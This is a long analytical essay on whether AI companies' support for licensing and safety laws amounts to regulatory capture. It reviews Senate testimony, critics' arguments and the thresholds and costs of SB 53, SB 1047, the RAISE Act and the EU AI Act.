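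Blumenthal nevertheless ended the hearing by praising them. He said that other industries tell Congress they favour rules and then oppose every actual rule, but that here he sensed a "genuine and authentic" willingness to take part. Marcus, who was sitting next to Altman, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious in person. Both impressions are weak evidence, and Blumenthal's test of whether a company supports a rule once it is drafted could only be applied later.

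Open-source developers had little part in the discussion. Stability AI, a start-up known for its open image-generation models, sent a letter that Blumenthal added to the record, and the investor Martin Casado argued for open source at a Senate forum later in the year. Two days after the hearing, as complaints about licensing spread, Altman wrote on Twitter that frontier models needed regulation, that regulatory capture was bad, and that the rules should exempt models below a capability threshold. He had told Ossoff and Welch much the same thing before the complaints began, though critics could take the tweet for a retreat.

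### The hearings of July and September 2023

Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July. He warned that within two or three years AI might supply the steps most people now lack to carry out a large biological attack. He asked for better security along the supply chain, testing and audits of powerful new models, and more money for the government's work on measuring AI systems. He also said that ever larger open-source models were leading down a very dangerous path.

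That warning supports the capture argument more than anything Altman said in May, because limits on open release would have hurt companies that compete with Anthropic by giving models away. But the two academics who testified with Amodei were at least as worried as he was. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, one of the most cited researchers in AI, recommended limits on who could have access to powerful systems. He and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, had both signed the letter calling for a pause, which would have stopped the most advanced work at Anthropic and every other lab. Their support for a measure the labs did not want is evidence against the claim that they were acting for the labs.

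On 12 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, supported licensing for advanced AI in high-risk settings. By then Blumenthal and Hawley had published an outline for a law with an independent licensing body, so he was endorsing something closer to a real bill. His support was not independent of Altman's, because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer and supplied its computing power.

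William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, sat on the same panel and was more sceptical of controls. "The AI genie is already out of the bottle," he said, arguing that anyone could read the published algorithms and send software around the world. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains large models, so it stood to lose if licences left it with fewer customers. Anyone who infers Smith's motive from Microsoft's interests should apply the same reasoning to Dally.

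### One scholar's reading of six hearings

These were three of the six hearings in a series on AI oversight that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined all six, a total of 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then marked statements of one to six lines, grouped them into themes and wrote memos on recurring ideas about AI.

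Leach found three such ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with the nation's interests and values. Industry witnesses introduced them, and senators often repeated them without the original caveats. Altman, for example, said in May that OpenAI hoped to build tools that might one day help with climate change and cancer, but that its current systems couldn't. In July Blumenthal mentioned curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

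Danger is not one of the three ideas. If the labs had won the senators over mainly by frightening them, one might expect Leach to have noticed, since she read 15 hours of testimony critically. The omission is only weak evidence that they did not, because she was looking for beliefs about technological progress and industry-friendly versions of the public interest, and could have passed over the warnings. She argues that the shared ideas made limits on AI seem impossible or un-American. That would be capture towards weak rules or none, the direction that most worried the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed.

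She coded the statements by herself, so it is unclear whether someone else would have found the same themes, and she gives no count of how often each one appears. She also writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, although her list has 21 names. Only Altman and Amodei were running a frontier lab when they testified. Her "tech industry" category also includes IBM, Nvidia and start-ups that detect fake audio and video, which would not all gain or lose from the same rules.

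Leach's shortened quotation from Altman matters more for the capture argument. Leach quotes Altman telling Ossoff that no new law should stop small companies and open-source developers from innovating, and treats this as small-business rhetoric in defence of "unfettered AI development". Leach leaves out that, a few sentences later in the same answer, Altman proposed a line above which systems would need a licence "in a very intense way". Altman may not have meant it, but this proposal is the opposite of a request for unfettered development.

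### May 2025: "disastrous"

When Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, the national theme that Leach describes had become the official subject. He testified at a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race", alongside Smith, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the official record, shows that Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, complained in his opening statement that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported testing regimes and official guidance. Later he asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." He said that if rules kept American companies from getting data, building infrastructure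 or making the products people wanted, customers around the world would use someone else's. Su and Smith agreed. Smith, who had supported licensing less than two years earlier, warned against "preapproval requirements", including those imposed by states.

Some accounts overstate the reversal. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, wrote that Altman had called it disastrous to require developers to vet their systems before release. Cruz had asked about government approval, in wording that invited a strong answer. Altman still accepted some regulation, telling Senator Amy Klobuchar that a risk-based approach made sense and Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough. In written answers after the hearing, OpenAI said it tested its models under its own safety framework and worked with the government's AI Safety Institute on national security risks.

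But he did reverse himself on licensing, which is a form of prior approval. He could have kept his 2023 position by telling Cruz that he opposed European rules for ordinary products but still wanted licences for the most powerful systems. He didn't, although Schatz gave him an opportunity by saying that nobody on the Democratic side was proposing European-style preapproval. Marcus (2025), in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, called the change an "about-face".

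The argument that rules hurt newcomers came up again in 2025, this time as a reason for fewer rules. In his written statement, Intrator said that uncertain and inconsistent regulation burdened newer companies such as CoreWeave most. Two years earlier, Altman had used the same concern to argue for a threshold.

### Why the position changed

On the capture argument, the change was opportunistic, and Salop and Scheffman's point about customers leaving for other suppliers makes this more plausible than it may first appear. In 2023 Altman could point to only a few companies at the leading edge. By May 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek was giving away strong models, and Altman told Cruz that America's lead was "not a huge amount of time". An American licence would then have handicapped OpenAI against competitors that didn't need one. A company that cared only about profit might therefore have supported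 licensing in 2023 and opposed it in 2025.

Someone who cared only about the public could also have changed position for the same reason. If a licence slows careful American developers while people download a Chinese model instead, it may add very little safety. Altman's 2023 requests also fit badly with a plan to exclude small competitors, because he repeatedly asked Congress to spare them. They fit better with a milder self-interest, in which OpenAI wanted to look responsible and help shape rules it expected anyway. He told Kennedy in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, still called it "not a normal company". But a chief executive without shares may want his company to win just as much as one who has them.

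Axios (2025) reported that the mood on Capitol Hill had shifted dramatically towards little or no regulation, and Fortune (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. Graham, a Republican, had been among the keenest supporters of a licensing agency in 2023, but in 2025 a Republican chairman scolded companies for having supported much less. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes Peter Wildeford's guess that Altman was mainly representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes".

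Smith changed his position too, which supports this explanation, since two executives are unlikely to have independently lost faith in licensing just as the party in power turned against it. But politics doesn't account for everything Altman said. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set standards for AI, Su, Intrator and Smith all said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it," though he allowed that it could help. The others gave their answers in front of the same chairman, so the hearing didn't require Altman to go as far as he did.

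Altman said that he had changed his mind. He told Schatz, a Democrat who wanted guardrails, that as he had "learned more about how the world works", he had become more afraid that regulation could go too far. He gave Senator Eric Schmitt a concrete reason: OpenAI often had to launch new products later in the EU because of the process there. This is believable, and a chief executive would learn it by running a growing company. But it is also a commercial grievance, so it doesn't show whether his beliefs had changed or only OpenAI's interests had. His answer to Schatz is somewhat better evidence of a change in belief, because it came closer to telling an audience something it didn't want to hear.

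Changed politics probably best explains the timing, with competition from China giving both companies another reason to go along. For the motive claim, the 2025 testimony matters more than the reasons behind it. A company still seeking a licensing barrier would hardly call prior approval disastrous when speaking to the chairman of a committee that could help write the law. The reversal does not settle what OpenAI wanted in 2023, because a company may abandon a self-serving plan once it becomes unpopular. The reversal also makes it harder to believe that Altman regarded licensing as essential to public safety.

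His position moved again in 2026. That September, in an interview with the Commerce Secretary, he called the Trump administration's voluntary review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at its "critical" level for cyber capabilities, which under the company's own rules requires stronger safeguards before release. This could be the situation Altman described to Hirono in 2023, when he said licences were for later, more powerful systems. His praise could also be another adjustment to what the government wanted, since by then the administration was reviewing models itself. A voluntary review is still much less than he first proposed, because it doesn't give an agency the power to refuse or revoke a licence.

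## Public argument: the case made by open-source advocates, investors and researchers

In July 2023, less than two months after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made a much more detailed case for one. Four of the 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two listed Google DeepMind and one listed Microsoft. Another contributed while working as an OpenAI contractor. Most of the rest worked at universities and think tanks.

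"Frontier AI Regulation" argued that rules about how people use AI would come too late. A developer may not know that a model has a dangerous ability until users discover it, and safeguards can fail after release. Models also spread. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. The paper therefore proposed that regulators be able to act before a model's release, and perhaps before its training. It would have required licences only for the highest-risk models, and said that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive. It also suggested that developers avoid open-sourcing potentially dangerous capabilities until they could show it was safe.

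In the version they revised that November, the authors applied the effect claim to their own proposal, writing that licensing could centralise power in the companies that held the licences and that regulators who depend on the labs' expertise might come to favour the industry. Their remedies included subsidies for small developers, powers to stop abuses of market dominance, and a waiting period before officials could work for companies they had regulated. They gave each remedy a sentence or two and did not show that these measures would solve the problem. Still, they and their critics disagreed mainly about how large this effect would be and whether the gain in safety was worth it.

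### Howard and the case for openness

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI models, had read the paper in draft. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that people can always use a general-purpose tool for harm, whether it is a pen, a computer or an AI model, so the only way to guarantee that the public can't misuse a model is to withhold it and offer a narrow service such as ChatGPT. The lab's staff would still have the full model, which they could retrain, study from the inside and use to build the next one, so their lead would grow. Everyone else who wanted power would try to buy, steal or bribe their way in, and a licensing board would decide who could compete lawfully. Howard thinks such a board might become the most powerful group in the world.

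If AI turns out to be very dangerous, most versions of the capture argument get weaker, but Howard's gets stronger. He says that if progress stalls well short of superintelligence, the rules would at worst be unnecessary and lead to some capture of a valuable market, and "we can live with it". He fears that AI will become the most powerful technology in history while the law confines it to a few companies. His argument doesn't depend on the warnings about AI being overblown or the labs being dishonest.

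The weak point in Howard's argument is his alternative. He wants everyone to have access to the most powerful models, because most people mean well and would use them to protect one another. That has worked fairly well for software, where a defender can fix a flaw soon after somebody reports it. It would work less well against a new pathogen, which could spread for months before anyone had made enough vaccine. Howard would secure laboratories and DNA printers instead of restricting computers. Anderljung and colleagues want both rules on models and screening of orders by companies that make DNA.

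Howard also says too little about what would happen without licensing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would keep their weights secret anyway, so licensing adds to the concentration of power only if it stops somebody who would otherwise have built or released a comparable model. By his account, the best open models of July 2023 roughly matched the labs' cheaper, second-tier models but not GPT-4. A licensing requirement for models well beyond GPT-4 would therefore have shut out future competitors more than existing ones.

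Howard says little about motives, though he points out that many of the paper's authors had ties to OpenAI and Google, or to organisations funded by those companies' investors, which hints at the association claim. But his acknowledgements count against a sinister reading. Two of the authors, Markus Anderljung and OpenAI's Jade Leung, gave him the draft, and a third, Yonadav Shavit, helped him strengthen his criticisms. Jack Clark of Anthropic also sent feedback. People secretly seeking a cartel would have had little reason to help a critic. Howard's own stake was small in mid-2023, though that December he co-founded Answer.AI, a company that builds on other people's models.

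Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (October 2023) makes the effect claim more cautiously. The signatories grant that open models carry risks, but say that rushing into "the wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power and hurt competition. They don't accuse anyone of wanting that result. More than 1,800 people signed. Some had money at stake, including employees of Meta, an investor from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, and three people from Mistral, a French company that releases open-weight models. Others, such as the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa and the security expert Bruce Schneier, had no obvious commercial motive. In Yandle's terms, the campaign for openness has its own bootleggers and Baptists. By December 2023, companies on both sides were lobbying for rules that suited them, as The Star reported in *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed*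 (2023).

The division between open and closed companies later became less clear. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, organised a letter supporting open-weight models, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists Google and OpenAI among the companies he rallied to sign it. Signing a letter commits a company to little, and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models. But critics had spent three years accusing leaders of Google and OpenAI of wanting to get rid of such models.

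### The argument that licensing wouldn't work

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, had already criticised licensing in June 2023. Their essay in AI as Normal Technology, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, starts with enforcement, arguing that criminals and hostile governments would train models without a licence. A government could make data centres report customers who use a lot of computing power, but training keeps getting cheaper, so it would have to monitor more and more people.

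Kapoor and Narayanan note that training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. If language-model training costs fell at the same rate, a model that cost $100 million, Howard's rough figure for GPT-4, would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. They also estimate that training Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, would cost less than $1 million. It took 384 chips 60 days, which would cost roughly $800,000 at the lowest hourly rental price they quote and $2.3 million at the highest. They conclude that licensing would cause a delay of a few years at most.

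They also argue that if only a handful of companies are allowed to build the best models, thousands of apps would share the same security flaws. A job applicant rejected by one employer's hiring model might find that every other employer uses the same model. Those few companies would also decide what chatbots are allowed to say to most of the public.

These two objections are in tension, because a licence that anyone can ignore can't do much to protect the labs. Both can be true if start-ups and universities obey the law while criminals don't, in which case the public would lose competition and gain little safety. If the rule applies only above a compute threshold, small developers can build better models without reaching it as algorithms improve, so the rule shuts out fewer competitors but leaves more of the dangerous models unregulated.

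Anderljung and colleagues agree that much depends on cost. They explicitly assume that advanced models will stay expensive, and say that if millions of people could afford to build them, governments might do better to regulate their use and prepare defences. They could also accept that licensing gains only a few years and still think the delay worthwhile, since vaccines and security patches take time. The dispute is partly about a measurable trend in cost, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

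Kapoor and Narayanan say in passing that lobbying for licences "can be seen as regulatory capture", but the rest of their essay does not depend on that claim. Neither ran an AI company, though their scepticism about AI attracted readers to their newsletter and, from 2024, to their book *AI Snake Oil*.

### Andreessen, Casado and the start-up investors

Investors were more willing to discuss motives. In a June 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists to AI. Yandle's Baptists may be right that drink does harm, but Andreessen calls his Baptists "naive ideologues". He calls his bootleggers "cynical operators" and says they usually get their cartel (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). He therefore makes all three claims, and he treats the sincere campaigners as unknowingly helping the cynical operators.

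In a podcast the next month, Marc Andreessen said that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", in which nobody could enter the AI business without fleets of lawyers and former officials. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*, reports that his firm's spokesperson declined to say which companies he meant. Because the companies are unnamed, they can't answer the charge and nobody can check it against their records.

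Andreessen's example was the American banking reform of 2010, which he said lobbyists had largely helped to write and which left the same giant banks in charge. But those banks had dominated before the reform, so their continued dominance doesn't show that the reform protected them. The closure of small banks afterwards, which Peltzman pointed to, is better evidence.

Andreessen doesn't object to big AI companies as such. In his June essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he says they should be free to build "as fast and aggressively as they can", provided the government doesn't shield them from competition. To prevent capture, he would have no such rules at all. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, that follows only if a captured rule would be worse than none, which depends on how dangerous AI is. Andreessen thinks the danger is imaginary, so his argument depends on his being right about that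 as well as about the labs.

Martin Casado, a general partner at the same firm, made a narrower case to a Senate forum in December 2023. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he predicts that licensing would create rules that "incumbent behemoths will exploit" at the expense of start-ups. This is the effect claim, which would hold even if the incumbents had never asked for the rules.

Casado also says that open models are safer because thousands of people can search them for flaws. Programmers can read ordinary source code, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way. He answers that recent advances have solved the "blackbox" problem of explaining why a model gives the answers it does, but the problem remains unsolved. A weaker version of his point still holds, since outsiders with the weights can run experiments that a closed lab's paying customers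 cannot.

Both men had a clear financial interest. Their firm invests in start-ups, many of which would benefit from cheap open models and from operating without licensing requirements, and it led a large investment in Mistral in the month of Casado's statement. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, which was giving its models away. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, had a similar interest but made a milder charge. He told TheWrap, in *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, that people who warn of doom might be "unintentionally aiding big tech firms".

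### Ng, LeCun and Hinton

In October 2023 some of the best-known researchers in AI argued publicly over the claim. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". According to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, replied that one fact didn't fit this "conspiracy theory": "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat."

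Hinton gave up a senior job at Google, which would be a strange way to serve Google's interests. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he is sincere and that his fear doesn't depend on a lab's salary. Yoshua Bengio had even less to give up, because he worked at a university and had no frontier lab's products to defend. None of this shows that the two men are right about extinction.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had already made a version of the charge that Hinton's answer could not rebut. On 29 October he replied online to Max Tegmark, a physicist whose institute had organised the letter calling for a pause. LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research, according to the post's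 text in DailyAI. About two days later he told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were helping such people "inadvertently".

LeCun at least named the executives he was accusing, which Andreessen had not done. His evidence was that they were lobbying, but companies lobby for many reasons, and what they asked for matters more. He also told Tegmark that very few of their academic colleagues believed in doomsday scenarios. That claim is hard to reconcile with the survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites.

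Meta, LeCun's employer, stood to gain from his position. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggests that Meta might want its open models to become a standard platform, as Google's Android did for phones, and to make money from services built on them. It adds that LeCun could have worked almost anywhere and may have inspired Meta's open strategy himself, so his statements probably reflect his beliefs. This fair defence applies equally to Amodei, who feared AI long before he ran a company that sells it.

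Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, instead accused big technology companies of using fear of extinction to promote their products. She and others thought this fear distracted people from present harms such as copyright theft and lost jobs. A company could benefit from that fear without any licence or threshold, so evidence for Whittaker's charge is not evidence that the labs want to keep competitors out. Elon Musk, who had started his own AI company that year, answered Ng on the effect claim. He said the risk came from supercomputers that cost billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). If so, a high compute threshold could cover the dangerous systems without restricting small startups.

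Ng was also wrong to say that companies were "creating" the fear, which is older than both OpenAI, founded at the end of 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be safe only if it were docile enough to tell people how to control it, and Stephen Hawking warned in 2014 that full AI could end the human race. Companies can still spread a fear for profit even if they didn't create it.

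In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* to the Senate's forum, Ng conceded that some people who voice these fears are sincere, then listed who benefits from them. Large companies could "pull up the ladder" behind them, non-profits could raise money to fight imaginary dangers, and individuals could collect speaking fees. In *Exaggerated fear of AI is causing real harm*, a 2023 newsletter article, he added legislators, who can attract donations by looking tough on technology companies. On this account, nearly everyone who might raise an alarm has an incentive to do so, whether or not the alarm is false, but people who deny the danger can also earn speaking fees.

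Unlike most of the critics, Ng tried to show separately that the fear was exaggerated. He imagined three steps to extinction within a century: a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves killing everyone (less than 1 in 1,000), other systems fail to stop it (less than 1 in 100), and it gains the means (less than 1 in 100). Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million. He called the calculation an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the inputs. Chances of 5, 20 and 10 per cent would give 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times higher. The steps may also be linked, because systems built in similar ways could fail together. The calculation also covers only one route to disaster.

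His policy proposal addresses the effect claim better than his remarks on motives do. He compared regulating AI by model size to regulating electric motors by horsepower, when what matters is whether the motor is in a blender or a weapon. He proposed that duties depend on the application and grow with the number of users, so that a service with 100 million users would have to disclose far more than a project with 100. This would spare most newcomers, but it would also miss a dangerous model stolen before it had any users, which is one reason Anderljung and colleagues wanted checks during development.

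Ng also had an interest, because he ran AI Fund, a venture firm that builds AI start-ups, and such companies benefit from free models. He has said openly that he strongly favours open source.

### Sacks, Anthropic and an investor who criticised it

Two years later the accusation came from the White House. In October 2025 Jack Clark published a talk in which he called AI a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Sacks responded with his charge of fear-mongering. Pietsch reports that Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

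The quarrel seems to have started with SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to be more open about safety. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic was the only major AI company to have publicly supported it. Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry, and that he would have preferred a single federal standard. He also said AI products needed something like the labels on food and medicine. His defence depends on whom the thresholds exempt, and the text of the law is better evidence of that than either man's account.

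A week later, Amodei (2025) answered Sacks, without dwelling on him, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that AI should be a matter of "policy over politics" and stressed how much Anthropic did for the government. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* notes that he also insisted Anthropic supported start-ups. Anthropic sells its models to start-ups, so it would be foolish to ruin them. But the capture argument is about the few start-ups that train competing models, and the reassurance is less convincing for them.

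Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, describes support for Anthropic from another investor. Hoffman was a Microsoft director and an early backer of OpenAI, so he was defending a competitor of both. Sacks was also a venture capitalist and had co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in technology start-ups. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asks whether Sacks was hypocritical to accuse Anthropic of capture, and whether Anthropic was hypocritical to express fear of AI while raising billions to build it. Even if both were hypocritical, that would not show how SB 53 affects competition.

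Some of Anthropic's critics think it asks for too little. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises Amodei for expecting very powerful AI within one or two years but wanting to start with transparency laws and leave binding rules until later. A company trying to shut out competitors would probably have asked for the binding rules first. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Amodei was calling for mandatory safety testing, and that critics were again warning that such rules would favour companies that already had the lawyers and security teams.

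Sacks repeated his charge that August. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) also reports a complaint from another critic that is hard to reconcile with it. The critic said that Amodei had helped turn the public against AI, which fed opposition to new data centres and made business harder for AI companies. This would hurt Anthropic too, since it also needs data centres. Frightening the public could still benefit Anthropic overall, but only if it led to a barrier to competitors that was useful enough to outweigh this considerable harm.

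Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir and runs the investment firm 8VC, is unusual among the critics because he is an investor in Anthropic, one of the companies he criticises. In September 2026 he called what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing "very dangerous" and warned of an "oligopoly" that would control AI policy, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). He also said he was proud of his investment in Anthropic.

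As an Anthropic shareholder, Lonsdale would probably profit from an oligopoly that included the company, so his warning deserves more weight than a similar one from Andreessen. He still has a competing interest, because 8VC also backs other technology companies, which might do better if many AI suppliers competed for their business. He mainly objected to people close to the two labs funding outside groups that campaign for stricter rules. Such funding would be a real link between labs and advocates, which LeCun never alleged in Hinton's case.

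### From effect to motive

| Critic | Effect | Motive | Association | Own interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard | Yes | No | Hinted at | fast.ai, later Answer.AI |
| Mozilla signatories | Yes, for badly chosen rules | No | No | Mixed |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Yes | In passing | No | Newsletter and book |
| Andreessen | Yes | Yes, naming nobody | Yes, unwitting | Start-up investments, Meta board |
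| Casado | Yes | No | No | Start-up investments |
| LeCun | Yes | Yes, naming three executives | Yes, unwitting | Employed by Meta |
| Ng in 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | AI Fund |
| Sacks in 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Venture capital background |
| Lonsdale | Yes | Suggested | Yes, through funding | Anthropic shares, other start-ups |

The best version of the argument makes only the effect claim. Kapoor and Narayanan come closest to it, and Howard adds a good reason to care about concentration even if AI is as dangerous as the labs believe. Their objections would hold even if Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were all sincere. But they object to particular rules, and a narrow licence with a high threshold might avoid some of their objections.

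The critics often infer motive from effect in a word or two. Ng did it with "so", Andreessen with "want" and Sacks with "strategy". They don't give evidence that a lab foresaw the advantage and supported the rule because of it. Foresight alone doesn't prove motive. Altman, for example, described the advantage in his 2023 testimony but asked Congress to avoid it. Calling Hinton an inadvertent helper of the labs only repeats the claim about effect, unless the labs shaped what he said.

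Ng became more cautious. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter published in The Batch in autumn 2024, he again listed incentives for spreading fear, including companies' wish to burden their competitors. But he wrote that any particular person's motives are "hard to guess", and that he preferred to argue about what a policy would do, such as whether it would stifle open source.

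## Legal texts and cost data: whom the rules cover and what they cost

Sacks blamed state laws like SB 53 for hurting start-ups, and Clark answered that thresholds could protect them. The text of SB 53, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), supports Clark. It puts no duties on a company that has never trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and it reserves the heaviest duties for companies that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. But the effect claim is about safety rules in general, and other legislators have set different thresholds.

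### Whom the laws cover

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | None in the order itself | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP for the stricter duties on general-purpose models | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the weights | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
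| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in computing costs | Safety plan, yearly outside audit, ability to shut the model down, no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for later violations | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
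| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | File disclosures, publish risk documents, report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 1047 would have applied only to models that met both its compute threshold and its $100 million cost threshold. From 2027 a state body could have changed the compute threshold, but the $100 million threshold would have stayed. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys a larger training run, so the bill would have continued to exempt companies with small budgets without being updated.

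New York started with a spending test too. According to Mondaq, the original RAISE Act covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, and exempted universities doing academic research. It also covered small models that a developer had trained on a larger model's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

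A revenue test favors new companies, even those that have raised a lot of money. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling anything. It could train a very large model and still avoid the heavier duties in both states. Legislators who wanted to protect OpenAI and Anthropic from well-funded challengers would probably not have chosen this test.

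The New York amendments give critics a reason to worry. They grant the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The department could therefore become a target for regulatory capture in the narrow sense, and the cost for smaller developers will depend partly on its decisions.

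The future of both state laws is uncertain. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to pre-empt or penalise burdensome state AI rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) expected states to challenge any concrete steps to carry it out. The order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so a lasting change would have to come from Congress or the courts.

### Disclosure and permission

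None of the five texts creates a licence of the kind Altman proposed in 2023. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are disclosure laws that require a large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The state can read the developer's report on a new model, but neither law lets an official stop the release because of an alarming risk described in it.

Even under SB 53's lighter tier, every developer above 10²⁶ FLOP must post a report on its website with each new frontier model, giving details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that similar disclosures under the EU Act go to regulators instead of the public. California's approach is probably better for competition, because a newcomer can borrow from the leading labs' published frameworks and save some of the cost of writing its own.

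SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must risk causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to the National Law Review. Another California State Assembly analysis lists exclusions, such as information from a model that is already publicly available in a similar form. A July 2025 draft, which the Assembly also analysed, would have required outside audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't.

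SB 1047 came closer to a licence because it would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. The developer would still have judged that risk, and the state's attorney general could have sued it for judging badly. The EU Act doesn't require approval in advance either, but it lets the European Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

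Much of the capture argument since 2023 has been about the delay and discretion that come with licensing. That objection applies to the proposals from Altman and from Anderljung and colleagues, but it has little bearing on the laws that legislators later passed.

### The thresholds in dollars

Nvidia's H100, for several years the standard chip for training large models, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In a real training run it spends much of its time waiting for data or for other chips. Suppose it averages 40 per cent of its top speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and rents for $2 an hour. Then:

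chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600)

| Training compute | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | $14 million | $21 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | $139 million | $208 million |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet provides a rough check on this calculation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that Anthropic used 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. At $2 an hour per chip, that would cost $50 million, and Dario Amodei has said the model cost a few tens of millions. The calculation leaves out salaries, data, experiments and failed runs, so a company that can afford a run of 10²⁶ FLOP probably has several hundred million dollars to spend.

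These costs fall as chips improve. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $93 million on newer chips that each averaged 9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rented for $3 an hour. SB 1047 would have exempted that model because it cost less than $100 million, but SB 53 covers its developer, though only with the lighter duties if the developer's revenue is small.

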